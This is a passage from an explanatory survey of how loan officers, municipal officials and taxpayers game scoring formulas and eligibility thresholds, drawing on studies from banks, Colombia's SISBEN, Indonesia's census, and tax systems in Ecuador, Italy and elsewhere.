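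*Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) analysed more than 30,000 applications. In the 2017 revision, officers with the bonus made 31% more loans, the loans were about 15% larger, and the default rate rose by 24%. According to the abstract, these officers attracted new applications, but the paper's tests showed no significant increase in the number or quality of applications. The officers approved more of the applications they already had, and in 17.4% of approvals they offered more than the customer had asked for, compared with about 3.5% for the other officers.

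The explanation for the rise in defaults changed between versions of the paper. *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2012) reports that officers with the bonus relied more on their own risk ratings, which they inflated and which did not help to predict default. The 2017 version reports almost the opposite. In that version, officers with the bonus gave credit scores about twice the usual weight, gave their own ratings much less, and ignored bad news from interviews. The rise in defaults is therefore better established than the reason for it. In both versions, the bonus made the officers' judgement less useful to the bank.

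The bank's credit model also stopped predicting defaults among these officers' unusually large loans, though it still worked for loans of a normal size. Nobody needed to falsify an input for this to happen. The subprime models failed in a similar way after lenders adapted to investors' data.

Evidence from the two banks suggests that paying for volume causes bad loans whether a system or an officer makes the final decision. The banks made different kinds of loans in different countries, so comparing them can't show which arrangement does less damage. Some evidence favours automated decisions. In *Rise of the Machines*, a randomized experiment in car lending, an algorithm earned 10.2% higher profits than human underwriters, with 6.8% lower default rates. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the algorithm's advantage was larger at thresholds where the underwriters'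 interests were likely to conflict with the lender's.

But discretion can also improve decisions. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) gave a random half of a group of lenders a slider for adjusting a machine-generated credit score, and the slides for *Rise of the Machines* summarize the result as a modest improvement on the machine. In a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question an AI's recommendations, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). The slides for *The value of Man in AI and Man* describe a Chinese small-business lender that let AI decide alone from 2021 to mid-2023, then returned the final decision to loan officers, who now use the AI's output.

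### A risk manager who could refuse

A bank can also keep the bonus and add a second person who doesn't receive it. Berg (2014), in *Playing the devil's advocate*, studied this arrangement using about 76,000 mortgage applications to a major European bank from 2008 to 2011. Loan officers there also had incentives to lend more. They could approve safer applications themselves, but a risk manager made the final decision on riskier ones.

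The risk managers could refuse a loan but not change its rating. The bank paid them fixed salaries and blamed them if too many loans went bad. Refusing every loan would have protected them, but the bank expected them to accept a certain share, and they accepted about 80%. They worked together in one city and never spoke to applicants. They received the documents electronically, including the income statement and the property appraisal, and could phone or email the loan officer. Because each risk manager always dealt with the same branches, they could learn which officers to trust.

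In one case, the applicants wanted to buy an old house that clearly needed refurbishment. The application didn't include the refurbishment cost, and their income couldn't have covered it. The loan officer had an incentive to overlook this, but the risk manager refused the loan.

Reviewed loans were riskier to begin with, so Berg couldn't measure the effect of review by comparing them with the rest, and instead used a change in the bank's rules. Until April 2009, risk managers reviewed only applications for loans larger than the property's value. From May 2009, they also reviewed applications for smaller loans from people with weak ratings. The odds of default on the newly reviewed kinds of loan fell by almost 60% relative to loans that the change didn't affect. Default rates in the two groups had followed similar trends before the change, and the fall came abruptly in May 2009.

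A second comparison uses the line between ratings 5 and 6 for loans of 90 to 100% of the property's value. After the change, officers could approve a 5 on their own, but a risk manager had to review a 6. Applicants with a 6 should have been slightly worse borrowers, yet 2.54% of them defaulted within two years, compared with 4.36% of those with a 5. Berg estimates that review cut the odds of default by about two thirds, after allowing for the trend across ratings. There was no such drop before May 2009, and the bank used the line only to decide who needed review.

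Loan officers might have edited risky applications to keep them away from the risk managers, which would make the unreviewed loans look worse and exaggerate the benefit of review. Berg used the first entries for each application to correct for this, and the estimated reduction in defaults shrank only from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

The effect is surprisingly large for reviewers who refused only a fifth of applications. For refusals alone to halve the default rate, the refused applicants would have had to default at three times the average rate. Reviewers who read the documents carefully could plausibly have picked out such risky applicants, but officers may also have prepared better applications when they expected a review. The study measures defaults but not how many good customers the bank turned away. It also compares one human with two, so it doesn't show how a system acting alone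 would have done.

### What the reviewer can see

Review can fail even when reviewers are paid on a different basis from the people they check. In *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015) examined 10,568 ratings of small businesses at six Swiss banks. Loan officers proposed the ratings, based partly on their own views of a firm's management and prospects. More than three quarters of the ratings needed approval from a credit officer, whose pay didn't depend on lending volume.

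Loan officers proposed higher ratings when they knew that a credit officer would review them. The credit officers expected this and lowered some of them. More experienced loan officers inflated the parts of the rating that were hardest for a reviewer to observe. Overall, review did not make the ratings more informative. Three of the banks required approval for over 90% of ratings and two for almost none, so the comparison partly reflects other differences between banks. The contrast with Berg's risk managers still makes sense, because a reviewer in another city can see from an appraisal that a house needs work, but no document shows whether a firm's management is above average.

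At the American bank, by contrast, a committee of the branch manager and the loan officer decided on each application. The manager's career depended on good credit decisions, but the manager worked beside the officer and probably relied on the officer's account of the interview. The bank also withheld the bonus from officers if reviewers found more than 5% of their approvals unsatisfactory. Neither the committee nor this rule prevented the rise in defaults. The risk-management division, which was independent and watched default rates every month, noticed the problem and persuaded the bank to end the bonus in early 2006, but it could do so only after a year of bad loans.

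Changing the officers' incentives may therefore be better than adding a reviewer who has to rely on the officers. In *Financial Incentives and Loan Officer Behavior*, Behr, Drexler and colleagues (2013) studied 240 officers at a European bank that rewarded loan volume but also penalized bad loans. When their existing loans performed worse, the officers made fewer new loans, which were better than average.

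Staff also change inputs for reasons other than pay, as the officials who altered welfare records in Colombia did. In January 2026 the Federal Reserve issued a prohibition order against a former Dallas loan officer who had allegedly falsified borrower data for at least $1.7 million in mortgages. According to Dodd Frank Update's *Loan officer caught enabling $1.7M in fraudulent mortgage originations* (2026), the employer had dismissed the officer partly for breaking its conflict-of-interest rules.

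At the European consumer bank, even an independent reviewer with all the documents could have missed the edits that best predicted default, because a debt that an officer omits leaves no document to check. The archive of attempts would have revealed many of these edits. A reviewer who saw all five versions of the €4,000 application would have quickly known that something was wrong. Only about 5,600 applications passed after first failing over 26 months, or about 215 a month across more than 1,000 branches, so the bank could have had a risk manager review every one.

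Once officers learned about such a check, some would probably leave out the debt on the first attempt. The bank would then need debt figures from a source its officers don't control, such as a credit bureau.

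## Colombia's poverty score and Indonesia's asset census

In many poorer countries, most people work informally and pay no income tax, so the government has no record of what they earn. To identify poor households, it often sends interviewers door to door to ask about things that tend to vary with income, such as schooling, what the walls are made of and whether the household owns a refrigerator. A formula then turns the answers into an estimate of how poor the household is. Economists call this method a proxy means test.

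A household can game such a test by reporting falsely, for instance by hiding its television when the interviewer comes, or by changing its real behaviour and not buying a television. Both send public money to the wrong people, but the second also leaves the household without a television. The loss could be more serious if the formula counts toilets or livestock. A study in Colombia found false records on a very large scale, while an experiment in Indonesia tested separately for false reports and changed purchases.

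### How SISBEN worked

Colombia's first proxy means test, known by its Spanish acronym SISBEN, ran from 1994 to 2003. The central government wrote the questionnaire and the software. The municipalities chose when to hold the interviews, typed in the answers and ran the software. According to CONPES's *Declaración de importancia estratégica del Sistema de Identificación de Potenciales Beneficiarios* (2016), a policy document from the national council for economic and social policy, each municipality also kept its own database, and there was no national one.

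The software combined about 24 answers on housing, utilities, education, family make-up, and income into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. In towns, families scoring 47 or below were eligible for subsidised health insurance. Other programmes, such as food for the elderly, began using the score after 2002. Families at the threshold were poor by most standards, with adults averaging 4.8 years of schooling and income per person at about 15% of the minimum wage.

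The formula determined eligibility on its own, but local officials controlled all its inputs. The officials were in much the same position as the European bank's loan officers, except that they stood to gain votes instead of a bonus.

### A break at 47

Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the records of about 18 million people in towns, roughly 40% of Colombia's population. They checked whether poverty scores bunched at and just below 47.

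Bunching works as a test for gaming because living conditions vary smoothly. Suppose a town has 100 families at each score from 43 to 52. Nothing except the eligibility rule makes 47 special, so there should be about as many families just above it as just below. If officials subtract five points from half the families at each score from 48 to 52, there will be 150 families at each score from 43 to 47 and 50 at each score from 48 to 52. Economists use the same test on firms' tax returns.

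The table shows the estimated drop in the distribution of scores at 47 for each year's interviews.

| 1994 | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 1.21 | 1.42 | 1.68 | 1.57 | 1.55 |

The first four estimates are indistinguishable from zero, and the other six are highly significant. The national planning department explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet some time after July 1997.

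Before that, local politicians seem to have timed interviews around elections instead. The number of interviews rose sharply before the mayoral elections of 1994 and 1997, when many people believed an interview was enough to qualify them for benefits. There were no obvious surges after 1998, when more people understood that they also needed a low score. In their 2011 article, Camacho and Conover call the timing of the interviews strategic and the later lowering of scores corrupt.

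"Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility" tests several innocent explanations for the break at 47. The formula itself might produce more scores just below 47 than just above, but the scores for all of the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers show no jump there. Colombia also had a recession in 1999, when its economy shrank by 4.2%. The recession would have made many families poorer, but it would have shifted the whole distribution rather than emptying the scores just above 47.

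For a more direct check, they applied the formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which people had nothing to gain from looking poor. None of the surveys had a break at 47. The 1993 survey scores closely matched the first SISBEN scores, but by 2003 the SISBEN scores were much lower than the survey scores. The number of interviews in poorer and richer neighbourhoods stayed fairly steady outside election periods, which suggests that the gap didn't arise because municipalities got better at finding poor families to interview.

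### Officials changed the answers

The simplest way to cheat would have been to type a lower score over the real one. Camacho and Conover tested for this by recalculating each score from the stored answers. The housing and utilities parts of the score matched for over 99% of households, the education part for 97.5% and the demographic part for 88.6%. The recalculated scores had the same break at 47, so most of the cheating must have been done through false answers.

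Most of the mismatches in the demographic part came from the figure used for the minimum wage. The formula measured income in multiples of the minimum wage, and the clerk had to type in that year's figure. If a family earns 150,000 pesos per person and the minimum wage is 200,000, the ratio is 0.75. If the clerk enters 300,000 instead, the ratio falls to 0.5, and everyone in the municipality looks poorer. Discrepancies of this kind turned up in 720 municipalities. A 2010 Universidad de los Andes policy note on SISBEN counts them as a sign of manipulation, but Camacho and Conover allow that clerks may have entered the wrong figure by accident.

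A few places did overwrite results. Four municipalities in one region had whole-number scores that the formula could not have produced, and all of these scores were below the threshold. In eight others, 14,354 families had a score of exactly zero, which would have required an extremely unlikely set of answers.

Someone who knows the formula can also find one set of answers that gives a low score and reuse it. Camacho and Conover therefore searched for municipalities and months in which an unusually large share of families matched another family on all four parts of the score. They flagged about 415,000 people. Of these, 97% had scores below 47, compared with about half of those in the 1993 survey, and 91% were interviewed after 1997.

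In the most extreme case, one municipality recorded interviews covering about 45,000 people in a single day, or about 13,000 households at the average household size in the data. The people lived in different neighbourhoods, but all had a score of 31 and the same schooling, earnings and possessions. The same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk handled all the interviews. Families copying their neighbours' answers could not have produced these records.

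It also shows a limit of the bunching test, because a score of 31 is far below the threshold. Suppose the invented town has 100 families at every score, and officials give a score of 31 to 250 families drawn evenly from the scores above 47. That would leave 100 families at 47 and about 95 at 48, a difference that is easy to miss. Bunching also can't show who changed the records. Families may have lied too, and Camacho and Conover mention stories of people hiding their possessions and borrowing children for the interview.

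### Votes and local monitoring

If politicians lowered scores to win votes, they should have done it most where elections were close. Camacho and Conover compared how close each municipality's previous mayoral election had been with the break in its scores during the six months before the next one. The break was about 0.18 standard deviations larger when competition was one standard deviation higher. They found no significant relation in interviews from earlier months or from the year before the election. Mayors couldn't serve consecutive terms, but they could help their party or run for another office.

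This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the break itself. The main result rests on only 132 observations, and one of the estimates for non-election periods, 0.07, is too close to 0.18 to rule out chance. The evidence on monitoring is weaker still. Municipalities with more community organisations or higher newspaper circulation had smaller breaks, but one standard deviation more of either went with a break only 0.04 to 0.09 standard deviations smaller. The circulation figures also date from 2004, after the first SISBEN had ended.

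Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that about three million people had their scores changed between 1994 and 2003, which is about a third of the number who should have qualified according to the surveys. The cost was about 7% of the health and social security budget. At most one in seven of the three million could be among the 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers, so most of the estimate doesn't come from individual records that look false.

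They also ask whether the cheating was necessarily bad. A family with a true score of 49 is hardly richer than one with 46, and if the people whose scores fell were in need, the changes may have done some good. But if officials chose them for their votes, the money probably didn't go to the families who needed it most.

### What later versions changed

The government kept the formula secret in the second version of SISBEN, which came into use in 2005. It also dropped income per person, which was easy to falsify, and set up a national database. In some municipalities it restricted interviews and new benefits before elections. The most important input was now the neighbourhood's official grade, from 1 for the poorest to 6 for the richest. Universidad de los Andes judged this version more robust, but people soon began asking for a lower grade on their forms. The national database at least let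 the planning department notice this quickly.

The third version, in use from 2011, left out the neighbourhood grade. Its formula was supposed to be secret, but municipalities could calculate a preliminary score before the planning department published the official one. According to CONPES, this let local staff and citizens find out which changes lowered a score, much as the European bank's officers had found out what would pass.

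CONPES gives the example of a family that had been living in a house but reported living in a single room. Nothing else on its form changed, and its score fell from 12 to 5.1. One category of dwelling accounted for at most 7% of homes in an independent survey but 24 to 43% in SISBEN, depending on the area. Between 2011 and 2015, the share of registered people with scores of 50 or below, who qualified for most programmes, rose from 70% to 78%, while the national rate of income poverty fell from 34% to 28%. Gaming explains only part of this. The formula used weights from a 2005 census, and people whose lives had improved avoided updating their records for fear of losing benefits.

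Under the plan for the fourth version, municipalities would send their interviews to a single national database and could no longer calculate scores themselves. The planning department would compare the answers with other official records and arrange surprise visits where the answers looked inconsistent. A presentation hosted by CEPAL, the United Nations commission for Latin America, dates this version to 2020. Colombia is now replacing it with a national income register, and El Cronista's *Reclasificación del Sisbén* reports that since January 2026 an automated system has been comparing databases to reclassify households.

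Official records are harder for families and local staff to alter, but they contain little about people who work informally. In 2016, a check against pension contributions found about 112,000 people in SISBEN, only 0.3% of those registered, with incomes above five times the minimum wage. One father earned over 6.4 million pesos a month, but his family had reported no income. The check could not have found anyone who earned as much in cash.

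### Televisions and SIM cards in Indonesia

Researchers studying Colombia had to infer gaming from old records, but *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment run inside a real test in Indonesia. Between June and August 2015, interviewers visited 25 million households, with about 92 million people, to update the list used for cash transfers, health insurance and other benefits. The government held meetings in every village and urban neighbourhood to explain what the census was for, but it never published the formula, which only a few officials in Jakarta knew.

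The team had the government add two questions to the form and choose them at random for each of the country's 34 provinces. The first asked about either flat-screen televisions or the number of rooms in the house, and the second about either active SIM cards or modern toilets. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Social Program Targeting Strategies*, a summary by the research network that helped run the study, 16 provinces got the television question and 18 got the SIM card question. The government left all four answers out of its formula, but households could not have known this. They could also expect the questions to return, since about 90% of the asset questions from the 2011 census were on the 2015 form.

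To measure false reporting, the team used a separate national survey of nearly 300,000 households, which has no role in deciding benefits. In March 2016, households in the provinces with the television question were 1.7 percentage points less likely to report owning a flat-screen television, a drop of about 15% given that about 11% of all households reported one. A year later the difference was 0.4 points and could easily have been due to chance. The other three questions had no detectable effect on what people reported.

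To find out whether people had really bought fewer televisions, the team obtained sales figures covering 85 to 90% of the market from a market research firm. Most households with a television had bought it before the census, so sales in those provinces would have had to fall by 61% for ownership to fall by 15% in about six months. Sales were about 5% higher than expected, a difference within the margin of error, and the team could rule out a fall of more than about 4%. They conclude that false reporting accounted for at least 96% of the drop in reported televisions.

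Phone companies' records also showed no significant change in the number of SIM cards, but these figures were much less precise and couldn't rule out a fall of 20% or more. Households didn't even report fewer SIM cards, which is better evidence.

People may have lied about televisions because that question seemed to matter most. The team estimated that if the formula had included the new questions, denying a television would have raised many owners' chances of qualifying by 12 percentage points, compared with 3.5 to 7 points for the other items. A television is also easier to hide than a room or a toilet. Households that hid one gained nothing, because the formula ignored the question and the survey didn't affect benefits. They were responding to a rule they had guessed, like the simulated borrowers in Ghalme and colleagues' study of secret lending rules.

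The result on reporting is less secure than the one on sales. It is statistically strong in the main analysis, but without the control variables it is no longer significant after correcting for the four questions tested. The experiment also measured only the effect of adding a question to a form that already had dozens. If older questions had already led households to avoid motorcycles, they would have done so in every province, so comparing provinces would not have revealed it.

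### Comparing the two countries

| | Colombia, 1998–2003 | Indonesia, 2015–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Who knew the formula | Municipal officials | A few officials in Jakarta |
| Who ran the interviews | Municipalities | The national statistics agency |
| Who stood to gain | Families, and politicians seeking votes | Families |
| What happened to reports | Many false answers in the test itself | Fewer televisions reported in a later survey, for a time |
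| What happened to real behaviour | Not measured | No fall in television sales |

The Indonesian team didn't check the answers in the targeting census, where lying could have helped people qualify, so we can't conclude that Indonesia had little gaming because its formula was secret. They found that people didn't change their purchases, but this doesn't show that the records were accurate. Camacho and Conover didn't study purchases. Both studies found false reports, and neither found people making themselves poorer to qualify.

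Comparing Colombia before and after 1997 is a better test of secrecy, because the country and the threshold stayed the same. The comparison suggests that knowing the formula mattered a great deal. But families were also learning around then that they needed a low score, which would have made lowering scores more valuable to politicians. The third version of SISBEN shows that not publishing a formula isn't enough to prevent gaming if the people who enter the data can try different answers and see the score.

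Banerjee and colleagues suggest that complicated, secret formulas may be common because they distort behaviour less than simple rules. Their example of a simple rule is from the charity GiveDirectly, which in its early programmes chose households by whether they had a thatched roof. The suggestion seems plausible for purchases, since few families would give up a television for a small and uncertain chance of a benefit. A complicated formula gives much less protection against false reports, because a family can deny owning a television and still keep it. False reports can also affect later decisions, because governments usually build their formulas from household surveys. If owners hide their televisions from the survey as well, the next formula will be based on the wrong relation between televisions and income.

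## Taxpayers who learn what the tax authority checks

Taxpayers supply most of the inputs to their own tax assessments, and they can respond to a check lawfully or unlawfully. For example, a shop can cut its opening hours to stay below a revenue threshold, or it can evade tax by leaving sales off its return. Tax data often shows that reported figures changed, but not whether the business itself did. In one campaign in Ecuador, however, the timing ruled out any change in real business.

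### Ecuador: more revenue, more costs

In 2011 and 2012, Ecuador's tax authority emailed almost 8,000 notices to companies whose tax returns for 2008, 2009 or 2010 showed less revenue than other records did. For each company, it had taken either the purchases its customers reported or its credit-card sales, whichever was higher, and added its exports and bank interest. The country had never used such third-party records on a large scale before. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) tracks how the companies responded. Because the tax years were already over, they could change only what they reported.

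In the notices, the tax authority asked for a corrected return. In those about 2008, it said only that the reported revenue was too low, but in the later ones it also gave its own figure.

| | 2008 returns (figure withheld) | 2009 and 2010 returns (figure given) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies notified | 3,136 | 4,857 |
| Share that filed a corrected return | 19% | 14% |
| Share of those that matched the authority's figure exactly | 6% | 36% |
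| Revenue added per dollar of shortfall, among companies that raised it | 36 cents | 93 cents |

Companies that raised their reported revenue also raised their reported costs, by an average of 96 cents for each extra dollar. Since they owed tax on profit, their tax bills hardly changed. If every company in the last two rounds had matched the authority's figure and changed nothing else on its return, tax payments would have risen by about $193 million. The notices brought in about $2 million.

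Honest bookkeeping errors can't easily explain this. More than a quarter of the notified companies had originally reported no revenue, which is hard to do by accident. If companies had forgotten part of their business, the forgotten part should have been about as profitable as the rest, but the correlation between the two profit rates was −0.01. Companies also tended to add hard-to-verify costs, most often under "Other Administrative Costs".

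Even so, many of the added costs may have been real. Ecuador's tax officials looked at reported profit as a share of revenue when choosing whom to audit, so a company could attract less attention by understating both revenue and costs. Suppose a company has revenue of $100,000 and costs of $70,000, but reports $40,000 and $35,000. It pays tax on a profit of $5,000 instead of $30,000. The authority then finds records of $80,000 in sales. The company raises its reported revenue by $40,000 and its reported costs by 96% of that, to $73,400. Only $3,400 of its reported costs are now false, yet it pays tax on a profit of $6,600.

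The example shows why checking one input moves evasion to another. The company wants to report a lower profit, and it can do so by understating revenue or overstating costs. A check on revenue makes only the first method riskier. The authority had some third-party records of costs too, but they were incomplete, so it couldn't tell an unrecorded cost from an invented one without sending an auditor. The simulated phone users in Björkegren and colleagues' study made a similar switch when retraining moved the weight from one behaviour to two others. Carrillo and colleagues also cite research on customs in the Philippines, where a crackdown on one way of avoiding duty led importers to switch to another.

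Ecuador's system only flagged cases. Staff checked the revenue figures of the companies they notified by email, and no company owed more tax until it filed a new return or an official pursued it. Most companies didn't respond to the email. Some never received it, and under Ecuadorian law the authority couldn't prosecute a company for failing to respond unless it had delivered the notice by hand.

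Letting the system send out tax bills by itself, based on the revenue records, would have solved that problem but overtaxed companies whose genuine costs were missing from its data. In the example, adding $40,000 of revenue to the original return gives a taxable profit of $45,000, 50% more than the company really earned.

### Italy: software that displayed the target

Italy went much further in telling taxpayers what it checked. Its *studi di settore*, or sector studies, began in 1998 and applied to businesses with turnover up to about €5.2 million. By 2004 they covered around 4 million taxpayers. Each business entered facts such as its floor area, number of employees and costs. Free official software called Gerico multiplied these by weights based on similar businesses and displayed the turnover the authority expected. A business that declared at least that much was safe from audits under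 the system.

A business that saw too high a target could declare more turnover, which is lawful and often makes the return more accurate. It could also go back and change the facts it had entered. *Taxpayers' Choices Under Studi di Settore* (Santoro, 2008) gives a weight of €7.04 per square metre for rented buildings. If that were the only input, a landlord with 1,000 square metres would have a target of €7,040. Entering 800 square metres instead would lower it to €5,632. The landlord could keep trying figures until one passed, like the loan officers at the European bank, but with no risk department storing the attempts.

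The share of businesses that declared less than their target fell from 51% in 1998 to 31% in 2004. That fall may overstate the system's success, because the targets barely rose. For businesses in the system from the start, the average target was €125,529 in 1998 and €127,715 in 2001. An earlier Italian analysis that Santoro cites concluded that the economy couldn't explain such flat targets and that businesses had probably understated their inputs on a massive scale. Many tax advisers admitted to having "played with Gerico". This evidence is indirect, because nobody had compared the reported floor areas with real ones. That comparison would have been hard to make, since the authority carried out almost no audits of the inputs until 2004.

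In Santoro's model, stricter checks on turnover can backfire when the tax authority rarely audits the inputs. The table gives his simulated results for the landlord, who expects a high penalty for declaring too little turnover and a 1% chance of an input audit. The floor areas follow from his formulas.

| How easy it is to falsify floor area | Expected risk of a turnover audit | Floor area reported | Turnover reported |
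|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Lower | 998 m² | €3,866 |
| Hard | Higher | 998 m² | €5,270 |
| Easy | Lower | 821 m² | €3,179 |
| Easy | Higher | 374 m² | €1,974 |

If floor area is hard to falsify, a greater fear of audits raises reported turnover, as intended. If floor area is easy to falsify, the same fear leads the landlord to report 75% of the target instead of 55%. But the landlord also lowers the target by falsifying the floor area, so much that reported turnover falls by more than a third. An authority that measured compliance by how close businesses came to their targets would see an improvement in both cases.

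Trade associations also had a say in the rule itself, because their representatives sat on the committee that gave an opinion on each sector's study. The same associations advised their members on tax. Santoro suggests that well-organised sectors may have obtained lower targets or inputs that were easier to alter, although he had no data to test this. Such lobbying is lawful, and checks on individual returns would not detect it.

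Santoro and Fiorio (2011), in *Taxpayer Behavior When Audit Rules Are Known*, looked at about 23,000 manufacturing firms in 2005 and found a large spike in the number declaring turnover at the target. Among firms at or below the target, those with full accounts, which had some legal protection from audits under the system, tended to declare less turnover relative to the target. That difference disappeared in some versions of the analysis, and past audit rates and fines had no clear effect. The study compares different firms at one moment, so it can't show that protection from audits caused the lower figures.

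Better evidence comes from a 2006 change in Italian law that ended the special protection for firms with stricter accounts. *Do Small Businesses Respond to a Change in Tax Audit Rules* (Santoro, 2017) used records of 71,000 small businesses from 2005 to 2008 and found that reported profits and turnover rose among those most likely to think the change raised their risk of audit.

The sector studies split the decision between software and officials. If a business reached its target, it was automatically exempt from audits under the system, so the software effectively decided alone. If it fell short, the software only flagged it, and officials chose whom to audit and then bargained with the taxpayer over what to pay. The European bank had done the reverse, making refusals automatic and leaving approvals to its officers. In both cases, people altered inputs to cross the threshold where the automatic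 decision changed.

### Did publishing the target help?

Di Gregorio, Paradisi and Sartori (2024) argue in *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance* that Italy collected more tax by publishing the target than it would have by hiding it. Most tax authorities keep their audit rules secret, and the history of Gerico seems to support that practice.

They used more than 26 million sector-study files from 2007 to 2016. Like Santoro and Fiorio, they found a spike at the target, which was larger in places with more signs of tax evasion and in sectors that sell to consumers, who don't report their purchases to the authority. Businesses learned their targets only months after the tax year had ended, so the spike must mostly reflect what they reported rather than how much they sold.

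From 2011, Italy gradually gave businesses that met their targets stronger protection from audits and promised closer scrutiny of the rest. Businesses that had declared less than their targets declared more, and some that had declared more than their targets cut back, but the increases were larger. Over six years, reported profits were on average 16.2% higher in sectors under the new rules than in sectors still waiting for them. Reported costs also rose, by 2% in the first year and 20.7% in the sixth, but unlike in Ecuador, they did not cancel out the extra revenue.

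The finding that stronger incentives at a published target raised reported profits looks fairly solid. The conclusion that publishing targets works better than keeping them secret is less certain, because Italy never hid the targets and the comparison comes from a model. The model treats each target as fixed, although Santoro's evidence suggests that businesses lowered theirs. It also leaves out the money that audits bring in directly, which is a main reason for having a secret selection score. To qualify for the stronger protection, businesses had to keep several accounting ratios within normal ranges, which would have made false inputs riskier, so some of the 16.2% may come from better checks on inputs.

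Italy overhauled the sector studies in 2018, replacing the target with a reliability score from 1 to 10. The stated aims of the decree that introduced the score were to encourage people to declare more voluntarily and to improve cooperation with the authority. Gaming may have contributed to the decision, but it wasn't the official reason.

### How knowledge of a rule spreads

Taxpayers can understand some rules without software. In Spain, a special unit monitors firms that report more than €6 million in revenue. *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2018) found that an unusual number of firms reported slightly less than that. The response was stronger in sectors where transactions leave a longer paper trail. This makes sense because closer monitoring threatens a firm more when there are documents to examine.

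Spain's threshold gives growing firms a reason to report less, whereas Italy's targets encouraged many businesses to report more. A firm can stay below €6 million by hiding sales, which is evasion, or lawfully by turning down orders. The threshold determines only which officials watch a firm, not its tax bill. This shows that people will also game a rule that only decides who gets a closer look.

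People learn more complicated rules from one another. *Using Differences in Knowledge across Neighborhoods to Uncover the Impacts of the EITC on Earnings* (Chetty, Friedman and Saez, 2013) studies the earned income tax credit, a US payment to low earners that is worth most to parents. The credit rises with earnings, levels off, and then falls. No employer reports what self-employed people earn, so they can report whatever income brings the largest refund. Reporting that income was common in only a few areas in the mid-1990s, but had spread to much of the country by 2009.

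People who moved to a neighbourhood where the practice was common soon began to report incomes that gave them larger refunds, but people who moved away didn't go back to smaller ones. This is good evidence of learning, since people don't forget a rule when they move house. An individual could evidently learn within about a year, although the knowledge took more than a decade to spread across the country. In Colombia, where the government explained the poverty formula directly to municipal officials, scores began to bunch at the threshold within about a year.

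The study also separates lawful responses from unlawful ones. Inventing self-employment income to increase a refund is evasion. But in the same well-informed neighbourhoods, wage earners changed their earnings to get a larger credit after having a child, mostly by earning more. Employers report wages to the government, so most of this change probably came from real work, which the credit was meant to encourage.

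### Algorithms and inspectors

Tax authorities also use algorithms to choose whom to audit. In Senegal, researchers used a risk score to select half of a year's audits, while tax inspectors selected the other half as usual. The score was based on inconsistencies and anomalies in firms' returns and in third-party data such as customs records.

*Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) found that audits chosen by the algorithm detected 47% less evasion than those chosen by inspectors and were less cost-effective. They were also 17 percentage points less likely to take place, and they didn't reduce corruption. The researchers calculated that even a machine-learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately. They attribute this to the inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and the limits of the data.

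The size of the gap varies between versions. An early paper, *How To Target Enforcement* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2021), found similar rates of evasion in both groups, with larger fines in the inspectors' group because the inspectors had picked larger firms. In another version of the later abstract, Bachas and colleagues put the shortfall in detected evasion at 89%. The 47% figure also appears in the *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026), for which World Bank staff reran the calculations. The algorithm didn't beat the inspectors in any version.

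The Senegalese algorithm couldn't order an audit by itself, since inspectors had to carry out the work and could leave a case unaudited. The result therefore reflects both the quality of the selections and inspectors' willingness to act on them. The study doesn't measure whether firms learned to game the score.

A second experiment in Senegal had the opposite result. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, varied how much the capital's property-tax census relied on officials or algorithms to value buildings, and compared the results with professional assessors' values. The algorithms were significantly more accurate and also fairer, both between similar properties and between cheap and expensive ones. The two experiments probably differ partly because a census-taker can record much of what makes a building valuable, while a firm that evades tax has kept the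 important facts out of the data. Disguising a building would also be harder than leaving an invoice out of the accounts.

Machine learning looks more promising for audits in Italy than it did in Senegal. In *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues used tax returns and audit results for all of Italy's sole proprietors. They estimate that replacing the least promising 10% of audits with the same number chosen by their algorithm would raise detected evasion by as much as 38%. But these taxpayers were responding to human inspectors, and the gain could shrink if the authority adopted the algorithm and taxpayers found out how it selected returns.

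The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), has used AI to select some returns for the research audits it uses to estimate unpaid tax. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported in 2024 that the IRS had not finished documenting how these models worked. If taxpayers adapt and a model stops finding evasion, staff who don't know why it picked certain returns could have trouble working out what went wrong.

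### Secrecy and random audits

For ordinary audits, the IRS has long used a secret score, called DIF, to predict which returns would yield more tax. Taxpayers know that the score exists but not how the IRS calculates it. However, Santoro and Fiorio report that many American tax professionals claim to have recognised its main features. An adviser who prepares hundreds of returns and hears which ones led to an audit has the same advantage as the broker with two hundred loan clients, and can pass that advantage on to people who know nothing about the score.

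Ecuador's notices offer some evidence on whether companies report more honestly when they don't know the tax authority's estimate of their revenue. Among companies that raised their reported revenue, those that knew the authority's figure closed nearly all of the gap between it and their original report on average, while those that had to guess closed little more than a third. Companies that had to guess may have underestimated how much the authority could see. Both groups offset nearly all of the added revenue by reporting higher costs. The comparison is imperfect because the authority chose the companies somewhat differently in the first round.

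Hiding the selection rule seems most useful when it keeps people from finding out which inputs nobody checks. Ecuador's companies could see that administrative costs were a safe choice without knowing the rule.

If the tax authority picks returns to audit at random, taxpayers have no rule to learn, because nothing a business enters can change its chance of an audit. But many of the audits will go to people who have done nothing wrong. In laboratory experiments that Santoro and Fiorio review, compliance was generally higher when the authority audited people who reported less than a cutoff than when it audited at random. However, a cutoff can also lead taxpayers to coordinate what they report.

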